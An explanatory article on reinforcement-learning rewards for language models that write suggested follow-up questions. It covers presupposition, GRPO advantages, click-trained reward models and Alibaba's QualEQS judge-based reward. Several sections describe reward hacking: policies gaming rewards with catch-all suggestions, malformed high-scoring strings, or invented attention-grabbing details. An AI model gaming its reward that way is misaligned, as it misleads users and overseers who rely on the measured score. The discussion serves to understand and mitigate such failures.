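# Factuality and Answerability Rewards for Language Models That Generate Suggestions

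## Suggested questions, their failures, and training by reward

Chatbots, search engines and online shops often show a few follow-up questions beneath a reply, so the user can click one instead of typing. Older systems picked these suggestions from a log of what earlier users had asked. Many newer ones have a language model write them from the conversation so far. The model can write questions for needs that earlier users never expressed, but it can also write questions that no sensible user would ask.

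Suppose a shopper tells a shopping assistant that they want a phone, and the assistant suggests three questions below its reply: "Can you recommend an Android phone with a battery capacity above 5000mAh?", "Can you tell me if it will rain tomorrow?" and "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?" (one Philippine peso, less than two US cents). All three questions come from the grading instructions that Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, wrote for QualEQS, a suggestion model for an Alibaba shopping assistant. The battery question passes, and the other two fail for unrelated reasons.

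### Out of reach, or false

The rain question contains no error, and a weather service could answer it. But the shop's assistant has no forecast to consult, so a shopper who clicks the question gets an apology or, worse, an invented forecast. This is a failure of answerability because the downstream system, which is whatever has to respond after the click, cannot respond usefully.

The peso question has the opposite problem. The assistant can handle it well enough by searching the catalogue and reporting that no such phone exists, but the suggestion itself fails on factuality because it hints at an offer that no seller makes.

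The two failures also need different repairs. Connecting the assistant to a weather service would make the rain question answerable as written, but no extra tool would make the phone cost one peso. A suggestion can also fail in both ways, as in "What dose of this vitamin cures diabetes?", which calls for medical advice from a shop and falsely assumes that the vitamin is a cure.

A question asserts nothing, but it takes things for granted, and those things can be false. A question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true, according to Belnap and Steel's definition, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. A statement keeps its presuppositions when it is turned into a question. For example, someone who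 asks "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" still takes for granted that there is a knave and that there were tarts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Presupposition*, 2011).

The peso question, "Is there an iPhone 15 for 1 PHP?", passes this strict standard because "no" is a direct and true answer. A yes-or-no question such as "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes only its background, that the meeting took place, and "no" answers it directly. If the peso question is reworded as "Which colours does the 1-peso iPhone 15 come in?", it has no true direct answer. Sun and colleagues use a looser rule, which rejects any question with clearly fictional or impossible content. The looser rule seems right for suggestions, because a shopper who sees the shop itself suggest the question has some reason to think that such an offer might exist. Linguists call it accommodation when hearers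 adjust their beliefs to fit what a speaker takes for granted, and a shopper can do that just by reading the list of suggestions.

According to *CREPE* (2022), a collection of questions with false premises from an online forum, such questions have no direct answer, and the fitting reply denies the presupposition. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes the same task as a choice between answering the question and correcting a false premise after identifying it. Correcting the user is awkward when the assistant's own suggestion model supplied the premise, so it is better never to suggest such a question.

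### True to the source, or true about the world

A factuality check can compare a model's output with real-world facts or with the text the model was given, and the two often disagree. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a text dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998. The answer is correct but unfaithful to the text. Researchers call a departure from the supplied text an intrinsic hallucination.

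The matching term, extrinsic hallucination, is less settled. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data and distinguishes it from factual error. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also defines the term by the training data, but its method compares the model's output with documents from the web, which is much closer to testing whether the output is true. For training by reward, the distinction that matters is between output that contradicts a supplied source and output that is false about the world.

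In an online shop, a suggested question can match the product page and still contain a false claim. Suppose the page wrongly lists a hair dryer at 3,000 watts, and the model suggests "Will a 3,000-watt hair dryer trip my fuse?" A checker that reads only the product page passes the suggestion, while one that has the manufacturer's specification rejects it. Both checkers are working correctly but measure different things, so a factuality score means little unless the reader knows which sources the checker used.

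### From imitation to reward

The simplest way to improve a suggestion model is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of the wanted output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in the examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, describes several training methods with one formula, which includes the source of the training text and a weight on each token. For supervised fine-tuning that weight is always 1, so good and bad examples count equally. Sun and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned on lists in which a shopper had clicked at least one suggestion, so the model also learned to imitate the suggestions that nobody clicked. Because the examples are fixed in advance, the model also gets no information about its own mistakes.

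Reinforcement learning works on the model's own output. The model writes something, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. In the vocabulary of the field the model is the policy, a rule that says how probable each output $y$ is for a given input $x$, and the number is the reward, $r(x,y)$. For suggestions, $x$ is the conversation and $y$ is usually the whole list. Chen and colleagues write the goal as

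$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right) \right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the policy differs from the reference. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every output.

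The KL penalty subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the reward. This makes the policy less likely to lose its other abilities as training raises its score. If $\beta$ is too small, the policy can drift a long way, but raising it too far leaves the policy hardly able to improve. In practice people choose small values, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the QualEQS training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty altogether.

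Fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the policy already sometimes produces. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. It wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages, and its developers restored the fine-tuning stage for the next version, DeepSeek-R1.

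### How GRPO uses the scores

A reward of 0.6 is hard to interpret by itself. For a difficult conversation it may be excellent, and for an easy one it may be poor. Training therefore needs a baseline, and an older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets one from a second neural network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. The policy writes several outputs for the same input, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. Each output $i$ gets an advantage:

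$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of outputs in the group and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much any single step can gain from changing an output's probability, and the KL penalty enters separately, outside the advantage.

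Suppose the model writes four lists of three suggestions for one conversation, and each list's reward is the share of its suggestions that are sound.

| List | Sound suggestions | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The mean is 1/2. The squared differences from it are 1/4, 1/36, 1/36 and 1/4, which average 5/36, and the square root of that is about 0.373. Dividing each difference by 0.373 gives the last column. (This uses the version of the standard deviation that divides by the group size, as in Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Software that divides by one less than the group size gets 1.16 and 0.39 instead.)

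List B has a positive advantage even though it contains a bad suggestion. When the reward applies to the whole output, every token receives the same advantage, so this update makes the bad suggestion in B more likely along with the two good ones. For the same reason, the one good suggestion in C becomes less likely. These errors cancel out only over many groups, because lists with bad suggestions score lower on average.

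The advantage also depends only on how an output's reward compares with the others in its group. If the four rewards had been 1/3, 0, 0 and 0, the list with a single sound suggestion would have had an advantage of 1.73, more than the flawless list A gets in the table. The absolute size of the differences between rewards has no effect either. Rewards spread evenly from 0.55 down to 0.45 give exactly the advantages in the table. So when four lists are about equally good, small random errors in the scoring can affect the update as much as a real difference would.

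If all four rewards are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that this holds however many of the outputs were wrong. Only the KL penalty can still change the policy, by pulling it back towards the reference.

Bay and Yearick work this out for rewards that are either 0 or 1. The strength of the update is then proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the outputs pass. If each output passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With groups of eight and a checker that passes 95% of outputs, about two groups in three are unanimous and produce no update. A lenient checker therefore slows training even when all its verdicts are correct.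 *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, samples extra groups and discards the unanimous ones, which requires generating more text.

### Judges and reward hacking

In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. A suggested question has no answer key, and simple rules won't catch every absurd price or every request that a shop can't meet. Developers therefore commonly use a judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. A trained reward model, by contrast, is a network that learns to give scores, typically from many comparisons between outputs. The judge's standards are written in its prompt, so a developer who finds a new kind of bad suggestion can add it there as an example.

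Training can raise the measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. For example, the suggestion "What are your most popular products?" fits after almost any conversation with a shopping assistant. The assistant can answer it, and it presupposes nothing false. If the reward covers only answerability and factuality, a policy can offer minor variations on that question to every shopper and earn the full reward while helping hardly anyone. The judge scores these suggestions correctly, but the reward leaves out usefulness. In other cases the judge makes errors, such as scoring a suggestion higher for its polished wording, and training then favours that wording.

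The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero avoided a learned reward model for this reason. In the passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), they warn that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and they used fixed rules for accuracy and format instead. Chen and colleagues keep a language model as the checker but attribute the problem to partial credit. If a change of style can move a score from 0.6 to 0.7, training will reinforce that change. They instead give a reward of 1 to an output with no detected error and 0 to everything else. That leaves fewer intermediate scores to exploit, but in GRPO the four lists in the table would then score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the policy would get no signal that B is better than D. Groups in which every output gets the same score would also become more common.

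The KL penalty gives some protection, but less against the bland question about popular products, because the penalty is largest for text that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference model already offers the bland question in one conversation out of ten, a policy that always offers it has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is 0.0023, while the reward ranges from 0 to 1.

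## Training on clicks, and what clicks leave out

A product that already shows suggestions gets feedback on them without extra work, because users click some and ignore the rest. A reward built from clicks needs no judge and no written definition of a good suggestion. The usual measure is the click-through rate, the share of displayed suggestions (or lists of suggestions) that users click.

A click reward needs traffic. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a suggestion model for Baidu's AI assistant. They used more than 20 million exposure records from 14 days of logs just to learn which suggestions people click. A newly launched assistant has no comparable data, so Sun and colleagues rewarded judged quality instead when they built QualEQS.

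### Turning clicks into a reward

Min and colleagues tried the obvious method, which is to treat clicked suggestions as good examples and ignored ones as bad. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes a fixed set of paired outputs and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. On a test set of 10,000 logged queries, the click-through rate fell by 1.4% relative to the fine-tuned model they started from. They attribute the drop to the randomness of individual clicks. Someone may ignore a good suggestion because they already have what they came for.

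To fix this, they trained a small network on the log to predict the probability that a user would click a given suggestion in a given conversation. Because the network learns from millions of choices, its predictions are far less erratic than any single choice. The policy wrote several lists of suggestions for each conversation, the network scored each list by adding up the click probabilities of its suggestions, and DPO trained the policy on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring lists. The click-through rate now rose by 60%, but a diversity score fell from 85.6 to 65.7 because suggestions that attract clicks tend to resemble one another. Adding pairs that favoured the more varied list brought diversity back to 86.0 and raised the click gain to 70%.

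Almost all the data goes into training the predictor. The policy needed little. Min and colleagues got a 64% gain from 1,000 preference samples, and increasing the number of samples from 10,000 to 100,000 added almost nothing.

Offline gains like these call for some caution. In an earlier paper from the same group, *From Prompting to Alignment* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the click predictor was used both to train the policy and to evaluate it. It predicted a gain of about 120% for general suggestions, but a seven-day live test of the same system showed 63%, which is still large but only about half the prediction. The predictor was trained on the original model's suggestions, and its forecasts were accurate only for policies that performed much like the original.

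Clicks also depend on position, since users tend to click the first item whatever it contains. Baidu's predictor takes the suggestion's position as an input, so it can separate the effect of position from the effect of wording. ByteDance discarded data to deal with the problem.

### ByteDance's system for Cici

Cici is a conversational assistant that shows three suggestions at a time. In *From Clicks to Preference*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained its reward model on 950,000 pairs collected over seven weeks. Each pair contains a suggestion that a user clicked and one that the user ignored higher in the same list. Because the user passed over an item in a better position, position cannot explain the choice. The drawback is that this method discards clicks on the first suggestion, which are the most common.

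The standard reward model for such pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each suggestion a single score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability of preference. Since clicks are noisy, Yin and colleagues built a network with two outputs: a mean $\mu$, which estimates how appealing the suggestion is, and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which expresses how uncertain that estimate is. The probability that a user prefers suggestion $a$ to suggestion $b$ is then approximately

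$$P(a \succ b) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\left(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2\right)}}\right)$$

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability and gives one half at zero. Suppose the mean for $a$ is 1 higher than the mean for $b$. With no uncertainty, the formula gives a 73% chance that the user prefers $a$. The chance drops to 68% if both standard deviations are 1, and to 59% if both are 3.

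When the network was trained on this formula alone, it inflated its outputs, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same factor lowers the training loss without ranking any pair better. The standard deviations climbed to about 15 and training became unstable, so Yin and colleagues added a term that keeps them near 1. In reinforcement learning, they also subtract $\sigma$ from the reward, which favours suggestions whose appeal the reward model can estimate with confidence.

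The click-trained score is one part of the total. Fixed rules check that the list has exactly three items, that its language matches the user's, and that the suggestions do not repeat each other's words. Suggestions longer than 12 words are penalised, and in an unsafe conversation the model must output a refusal instead of a list. Skywork, a ready-made reward model, supplies a general quality score. A judge adds a 1 or a 0, and under the prompt given in the paper, it gives a 0 only to meaningless follow-ups such as "Hello". The last term penalises text that the original model would have been unlikely to write.

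None of these terms measures whether a suggestion's premise is true or whether Cici can answer it. The standard for human raters does cover both, ruling out suggestions that invent facts or ask for something the assistant can't do, such as make a video. But the raters' score only counts useful suggestions, so the results do not show how often either fault occurred.

| Training of the suggestion model | Human-rated gain | Click-through gain |
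|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0 | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +39 | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning on samples chosen by the Bradley-Terry model | +65 | 30.4% |
| GRPO with the Bradley-Terry model | +74 | 31.2% |
| GRPO with the mean-and-variance model | +80 | 34.0% |

The click figures come from a week of live traffic, with 5% of users assigned to each version. For the human ratings, a language model and then six experts counted the useful suggestions in 100 lists of three. A gain of +80 therefore means 0.8 more useful suggestions per list than with prompting alone.

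Most of the click gain came before any reinforcement learning. The third row of the table shows rejection sampling, a simpler method. The fine-tuned model wrote 50 candidates per conversation, the reward model ranked them, and the three best distinct ones became a new fine-tuning example. Switching to GRPO with the same reward model added 0.8 percentage points of click gain. Yin and colleagues give no margin of error, and a difference that small could be chance. GRPO's advantage is a little clearer in the human ratings, where it had nine more useful suggestions out of 300.

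The choice of fine-tuning data mattered far more. Yin and colleagues saw a gain of 11.3% when they fine-tuned on every list that contained a click, including the suggestions nobody had clicked. They then trained a larger model on the clicked suggestions alone and used its output to assemble varied lists of three. Fine-tuning on those lists gave the 24.7% gain in the table. A team with a click log might reasonably start with this second method and add reinforcement learning only if the remaining few points justify the extra work.

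### When the policy leaves the reward model's data behind

On held-out pairs from the same period as its training data, the mean-and-variance model picked the clicked suggestion 67.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy held at 67.7% on pairs collected four weeks later. When Yin and colleagues tested it on suggestions from a changed policy, trained by rejection sampling, accuracy fell to 59.0%, which removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. A Bradley-Terry model four times larger did only slightly better on these suggestions, at 60.1%.

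Some of that fall may have a harmless explanation. Rejection sampling trains the policy on top-ranked suggestions, so the suggestions in a list are probably closer in quality and harder to tell apart. The model's confidence reflected the change, dropping from an average of 0.331 to 0.224, and the model was more often right on the pairs where its confidence was high.

The reward model's errors do not cancel out, because training makes the suggestions it overrates more common and drives out those it underrates. The penalty on unlikely text is meant to stop this. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given language model. For a suggestion $s$ of $T$ tokens in a conversation $x$, the logarithm of the perplexity is

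$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(s \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $s_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. If the original model gave each token a probability of one half, the value is 0.69. If it gave each token one chance in a hundred, the value is 4.6.

The reward model's training data comes from users clicking or ignoring the suggestions they were shown, which the original model wrote. A suggestion's probability under the original model therefore also estimates how often it would occur in that data. In a given conversation, a ten-token suggestion with a probability of one half per token would turn up about once in a thousand attempts. With a probability of one in a hundred per token, it would turn up once in $10^{20}$. The reward model's score for the second suggestion is a guess, because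 its training data almost certainly contained nothing similar.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested this link in general language-model training, not on suggestions. They separated responses containing only tokens supported by the reward model's training data from those with at least one unsupported token. They treated a stronger model's verdicts as correct and found that the reward model chose the better response 75.9% of the time in the supported group and 58.1% in the other. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

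The perplexity term was essential for Cici. Without it, the human-rated gain fell from +80 to +40, about the same as the +39 from supervised fine-tuning alone, and the policy sometimes produced malformed strings that earned high rewards. Training also included a KL penalty, but as Yin and colleagues write it, that penalty compares the policy with its own previous version. It limits the size of each step but lets many small steps add up, whereas the perplexity term is always measured against the original model.

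The perplexity penalty lowers the reward for unusual but helpful suggestions, such as one that names a rare product, because these have high perplexity too. A KL penalty measured from the original model would at least allow variety, because it is zero when the policy matches the original model's full output distribution. A perplexity penalty is lowest when the policy repeats the original model's most predictable phrases, so it makes sense that the Cici reward also includes a diversity term.

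### Suggestions that are popular everywhere

Perplexity does not protect against suggestions that the original model writes frequently. Yin and colleagues found that their reward model gave positive scores to "Make it more engaging" after requests for ten questions about computers and for a definition of honesty for first-graders, and after a query about an oath in Tagalog. The reward model also gave much higher scores to suggestions with certain opening words. "Make it more specific to a particular type of computer" scored 3.34, while "Can you focus on a particular type of computer?" scored 0.14.

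According to Yin and colleagues, these patterns reflect real preferences in the click data. That makes them harder to remove than malformed strings. "Make it more engaging" is a catch-all, like the question about a shop's most popular products, and users do click it.

In other products, the words that attract clicks can push a model towards falsehood. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao et al., 2025) describes this problem in push notifications for the video platform Kuaishou. Mentions of pop idols and specific numbers substantially increase clicks, so a policy rewarded for clicks can learn to insert names and figures that have no basis in the video. Bie and colleagues put off reinforcement learning for that reason and use their click-trained model only to choose among finished candidates. They don't report how often models invented such details. Notifications also make claims directly, while suggested questions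 only presuppose them. Still, "Why did this phone's price drop 40%?" could attract clicks in the same way, whether or not the price had dropped.

### Clicks with a checklist

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment*, combine predicted clicks with a stricter test of quality. Their system writes three suggestions at a time for a large conversational assistant, and each suggestion earns

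$$r = 0.6\,c + 0.4\,p$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of a click. A judge sets $c$ to 1 if the suggestion has none of the faults on a checklist, such as awkward wording, outdated content or irrelevance, and to 0 otherwise.

With these weights, a suggestion that fails the checklist earns at most 0.4, since $p$ is at most 1, and one that passes earns at least 0.6. A high $p$ therefore cannot make up for a failed item. Clicks only affect the order among suggestions that pass and among those that fail.

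Liu and colleagues also try to keep GRPO from reinforcing a bad suggestion along with its good neighbours. They normalise the rewards of all suggestions in the group together and compute a separate advantage for each position $t$ in a list of $K$:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{K}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,\tilde r_k$$

where $\tilde r_k$ is the normalised reward of suggestion $k$ and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Each suggestion gets credit for its own quality and, slightly discounted, for the quality of those after it, because earlier suggestions influence what the model writes next.

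The credit each suggestion receives still depends partly on the suggestions that follow it. Suppose half the suggestions in a group are sound, so the normalised reward is +1 for a sound suggestion and −1 for a bad one. In a list with two sound suggestions followed by a bad one, the advantages are 1.05, 0.05 and −1, and training discourages the bad suggestion. If the bad suggestion comes first, the advantages are 0.85, 1.95 and 1, so this part of the update makes the bad suggestion more likely. A much smaller $\gamma$ would fix that, but Liu and colleagues tested only values from 0.90 to 1, which all performed about equally well.

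A second advantage, shared by the whole list, rewards coverage of different user intents. "How to learn Python" and "Python tutorials" have different words but serve one purpose, so a check for repeated words would miss the redundancy. For each training conversation, a language model proposes several things the user may want next and human annotators verify them. The coverage of an intent $z$ by a list is

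$$P_{\mathrm{cov}}(z) = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathrm{sim}(q_k,z))\bigr)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of suggestion $q_k$ and the intent. The reward is the average over all intents. It varies very little: three suggestions with zero similarity to an intent still score 0.875, and three perfect matches score 0.98. GRPO's normalisation stretches these small differences, noise included.

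In a one-week live test, supervised fine-tuning raised the click-through rate by 27.1% over prompting, ordinary GRPO by 43.5% and the full method by 48.2%. The full method's rate was 3.25% higher than GRPO's (p = 0.02). Reinforcement learning improved on fine-tuning by more than it did for Cici, but the test didn't include a model trained by rejection sampling, which might have achieved some of that gain with fewer resources.

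The ablations suggest that clicks and the checklist measure different things. Human raters compared each reduced system with the full one, and the score is the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

| Removed from training | Human rating against the full system | Checklist pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.88 |
| Click reward | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Checklist reward | −0.09 | 0.62 |
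| Intent-coverage reward | −0.12 | 0.83 |
| Separate credit for each suggestion | −0.07 | 0.83 |

Removing the click reward hurt human ratings about as much as removing the checklist. In the Cici results, the human-rated gain also fell, from +80 to +44, without the click-trained model. Clicks evidently carry information about what people want that a written standard misses. But the raters' criteria in Liu and colleagues' study cover relevance, wording and novelty, not whether the assistant can answer the suggestion or whether its premise is true, so a system could improve on every row of this table and still suggest impossible requests as often as before.

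### What happens after the click

Users decide whether to click a suggestion before the answer exists, based on the suggestion's wording and what they expect to get. A reward model trained on clicks therefore cannot distinguish a suggestion that leads to a good answer from an equally attractive one that leads to an apology for not being able to answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that click-through rate does not directly measure satisfaction or task success.

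Clicks may capture answer quality indirectly, since users who keep getting bad answers should stop clicking. In the Baidu live test, the improvement grew over the seven days, which Min and colleagues take as a sign of a better user experience, but a week is a short time for trust to build or wear away. Even if bad answers did reduce clicks, they would reduce them for the assistant's suggestions in general, and the log would not show which suggestions had disappointed users.

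Behaviour after a click is more informative than the click itself. Some systems record how long users stay or whether they buy something, although Min and colleagues left such signals out because fewer products have them. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a study of news recommendation, also counted cancelled clicks, a sign that an article was not what the reader wanted. Personalised ranking raised the click-through rate by over 14% while the rate of cancelled clicks stayed constant, so misleading headlines probably did not cause the extra clicks.

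A similar count for suggestions would detect some unanswerable questions, because a user who gets an apology is likely to leave or rephrase. It would detect far fewer questions with false premises. If a shopper clicks "Which colours does the 1-peso iPhone 15 come in?" and the assistant invents a list of colours, the shopper may read the whole list and be logged as a satisfied user.

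## Asking a language model whether a suggestion is answerable and true

A judge can score a suggestion before any user sees it, so a new product can train its suggestion model without waiting for millions of clicks. A judge can also reject a suggestion that attracts clicks for bad reasons, such as one about an iPhone for one dollar. In QualEQS (also published as Cold-EQS), Sun and colleagues use clicks only to select the training data and get the reward from a judge.

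### The training pipeline

Sun and colleagues first used a ready-made model, Qwen-Flash, which is a fast model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It wrote three suggestions at a time for 5% of the shop's traffic. They instructed the model to write short suggestions in the user's voice that would narrow down a broad request, such as "flowers", or offer alternatives or related products if the request was already specific. If the request was unclear, the model was to guess what the shopper meant.

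The training data contains 5,914 inputs for which a shopper clicked at least one suggestion and 10,535 for which nobody clicked. An input consists of the shopper's latest message, the conversation so far and a user profile. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model small enough for live use, on the clicked lists, which taught it to imitate Qwen-Flash. They mixed in general question-and-answer data to keep the model from forgetting its other skills. Without that data, the share of flawless lists after fine-tuning was 46.6% instead of 50.5%.

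The next step was GRPO on the clicked inputs. The model wrote several lists for each input, and a larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judged them. The trained model then wrote suggestions for the inputs without clicks, and the judge scored those too. The inputs whose suggestions varied most in quality were added to the clicked ones for another round of GRPO. After each round, the improved model wrote new suggestions for the unclicked inputs, and the selection was repeated. The gains levelled off after three rounds.

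### Three rules and one number

The judge's prompt contains rules for answerability, factuality and information gain, which is whether a suggestion adds anything to what the shopper has already asked. The information gain rule guards against catch-all suggestions such as the question about the shop's most popular products.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | "Does this Bluetooth headset support active noise cancellation?" | "What type of product do you want to buy?" |
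| Factuality | "Which Type-C cables support fast charging?" | "Are there wireless earbuds that don't require charging?" |
| Information gain, after "I want to buy a router" | A request for a Xiaomi router with Wi-Fi 6 that costs less than 2,500 PHP | "Can you recommend a router?" |

To count as answerable, a suggestion must be something a real user would ask in the app about products or the shop's own services, or as everyday small talk. The rule excludes questions about people's private lives, subjects such as medicine and the weather, and questions the assistant would ask the shopper. The factuality rule is narrower and excludes only clearly fictional or impossible content. For information gain, a suggestion must deepen or refine the request, and any budget it mentions must include a figure, so "Are there cheaper phones?" fails.

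The reward for a list of $k$ suggestions is

$$r = r_{\mathrm{f}}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{\mathrm{ans}}(s_i)\, r_{\mathrm{fact}}(s_i)\, r_{\mathrm{info}}(s_i)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{f}}$ scores the format of the whole output and the other three terms score suggestion $s_i$ on the three criteria. Suppose a shopper writes "I want wireless earbuds", and each score is either 0 or 1.

| Suggestion | Answerability | Factuality | Information gain | Product |
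|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have noise-cancelling earbuds under 2,000 PHP?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Are there wireless earbuds that don't require charging?" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Can you recommend wireless earbuds?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products average 1/3, so a list with a correct format gets a reward of 1/3. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a suggestion that fails on just one of them gets no credit, whereas adding the scores would give it two thirds.

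The formula needs separate scores for each suggestion, but the prompt printed in the paper makes the judge score the list as a whole. The judge returns the number of suggestions that break no rule, along with a count for each criterion. For the earbuds list, it would return 1 overall, with 3 for answerability, 2 for factuality and 2 for information gain. If all scores are 0 or 1, dividing the overall count by three gives the reward in the formula. However, the suggestions can't be rewarded separately, because the counts don't show which ones failed.

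The treatment of errors is harder to defend. When a call to the judge fails, the list gets a reward of 0. Sun and colleagues describe this as neutral, but 0 is the lowest possible reward, and GRPO treats it as if it reflected the judge's verdict. If the call fails for one of four flawless lists, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The list with the failed call gets an advantage of −1.73, so training pushes the model away from it. Leaving that list out of the group would be neutral, as would giving it the average reward of the others.

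### Which inputs to train on again

To choose inputs for the next round, Sun and colleagues compute the variance of the scores within one list:

$$u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(R(s_i)-\bar R\bigr)^2$$

Here $R(s_i)$ is the score of suggestion $i$ and $\bar R$ is the list's average score. They call $u$ uncertainty and use it to find hard and ambiguous cases.

When three suggestions each score 0 or 1, $u$ is 2/9 if some pass and some fail, and 0 if all three pass or all three fail. An input for which all the model's suggestions fail therefore gets the same priority as one for which they all pass.

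Selecting inputs by $u$ also suits GRPO poorly, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of lists that all earn the same reward. If every list the model writes for an input has two good suggestions and one bad one, the input gets the highest possible $u$, although every list earns 2/3. An input for which half the lists are flawless and half are worthless would be ideal for training, but $u$ is 0 for each of those lists. Measuring the variance between the rewards of several lists would suit GRPO better, but it would require generating and judging more text during selection.

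Even so, the selection seems to help. The full system wrote flawless lists for 86.1% of test inputs, compared with 81.6% when Sun and colleagues trained on all the unclicked inputs instead of the selected ones, and 76.9% when they used no unclicked inputs. So about half of the 9.2-point gain came from having more varied inputs, and the other half from selecting among them.

That second half is uncertain. The standard deviations in the paper, 0.7 and 0.9 points, measure variation across three repeats of each experiment, but not the variation that comes from which 500 inputs were chosen for the test set. If the two results came from independent samples of that size, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The true error is probably smaller because both systems were tested on the same inputs. The judge may also be biased. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge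 Estimation* (2026), even a modest bias can make the worse system appear better when two systems are nearly tied. A gap of 4.5 points is not quite a tie, but a slight bias towards one system could account for a good part of it.

The published averages also allow a rough check on the inputs that the selection skips. In the test, QualEQS wrote about 141 bad suggestions in about 70 lists, or 2.0 per faulty list. Without the selection, it wrote about 174 in 92 lists, or 1.9 per faulty list. An average of two means that lists with three bad suggestions were roughly as common as lists with one. The increase from 1.9 to 2.0 is too small to prove anything, but it is what one would expect if the selection fixes lists with both good and bad suggestions and skips inputs for which every suggestion is bad.

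### What improved

For the offline test, a stronger model, Qwen3-Max, applied the same three criteria to suggestions for 500 inputs. Strict accuracy is the percentage of lists in which all three suggestions meet all three criteria, and the valid rate is the percentage of individual suggestions that do.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Valid rate | Answerability | Factuality | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
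| Qwen3-4B, prompting only | 36.7 | 53.2 | 62.1 | 95.1 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 68.8 | 82.3 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| GRPO only | 51.9 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 96.8 | 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 76.9 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| QualEQS, with repeated rounds | 86.1 | 90.6 | 94.7 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| Qwen-Flash, prompting only | 75.4 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 |

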